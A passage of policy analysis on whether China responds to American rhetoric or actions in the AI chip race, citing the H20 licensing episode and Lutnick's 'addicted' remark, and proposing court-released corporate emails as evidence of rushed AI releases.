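The most useful evidence would come from periods when American words and actions moved in opposite directions. After July 2025 the rhetoric intensified while Washington loosened its chip controls. If Beijing responds mainly to actions, it should have become more willing to rely on American chips, but Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 soon after Washington agreed to license it again. That August the Financial Times reported that Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, had insulted some Chinese leaders by saying on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

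This is an unusually specific report of American words changing Chinese behavior. But Lutnick was boasting about dependence, not about a race to AGI, and Beijing already wanted companies to buy domestic chips. Its reaction also makes little sense if it was in a hurry to reach AGI, because it would then have bought every chip it could get.

Records of how decisions were made would be better still. Chinese officials' papers may stay closed for decades, as the Soviet files on germ weapons have. American companies are easier to study because they sue one another and courts publish their emails. If executives brought forward a release or cut a safety test, their emails could show whether they were worried about DeepSeek, Google or a speech in Washington.
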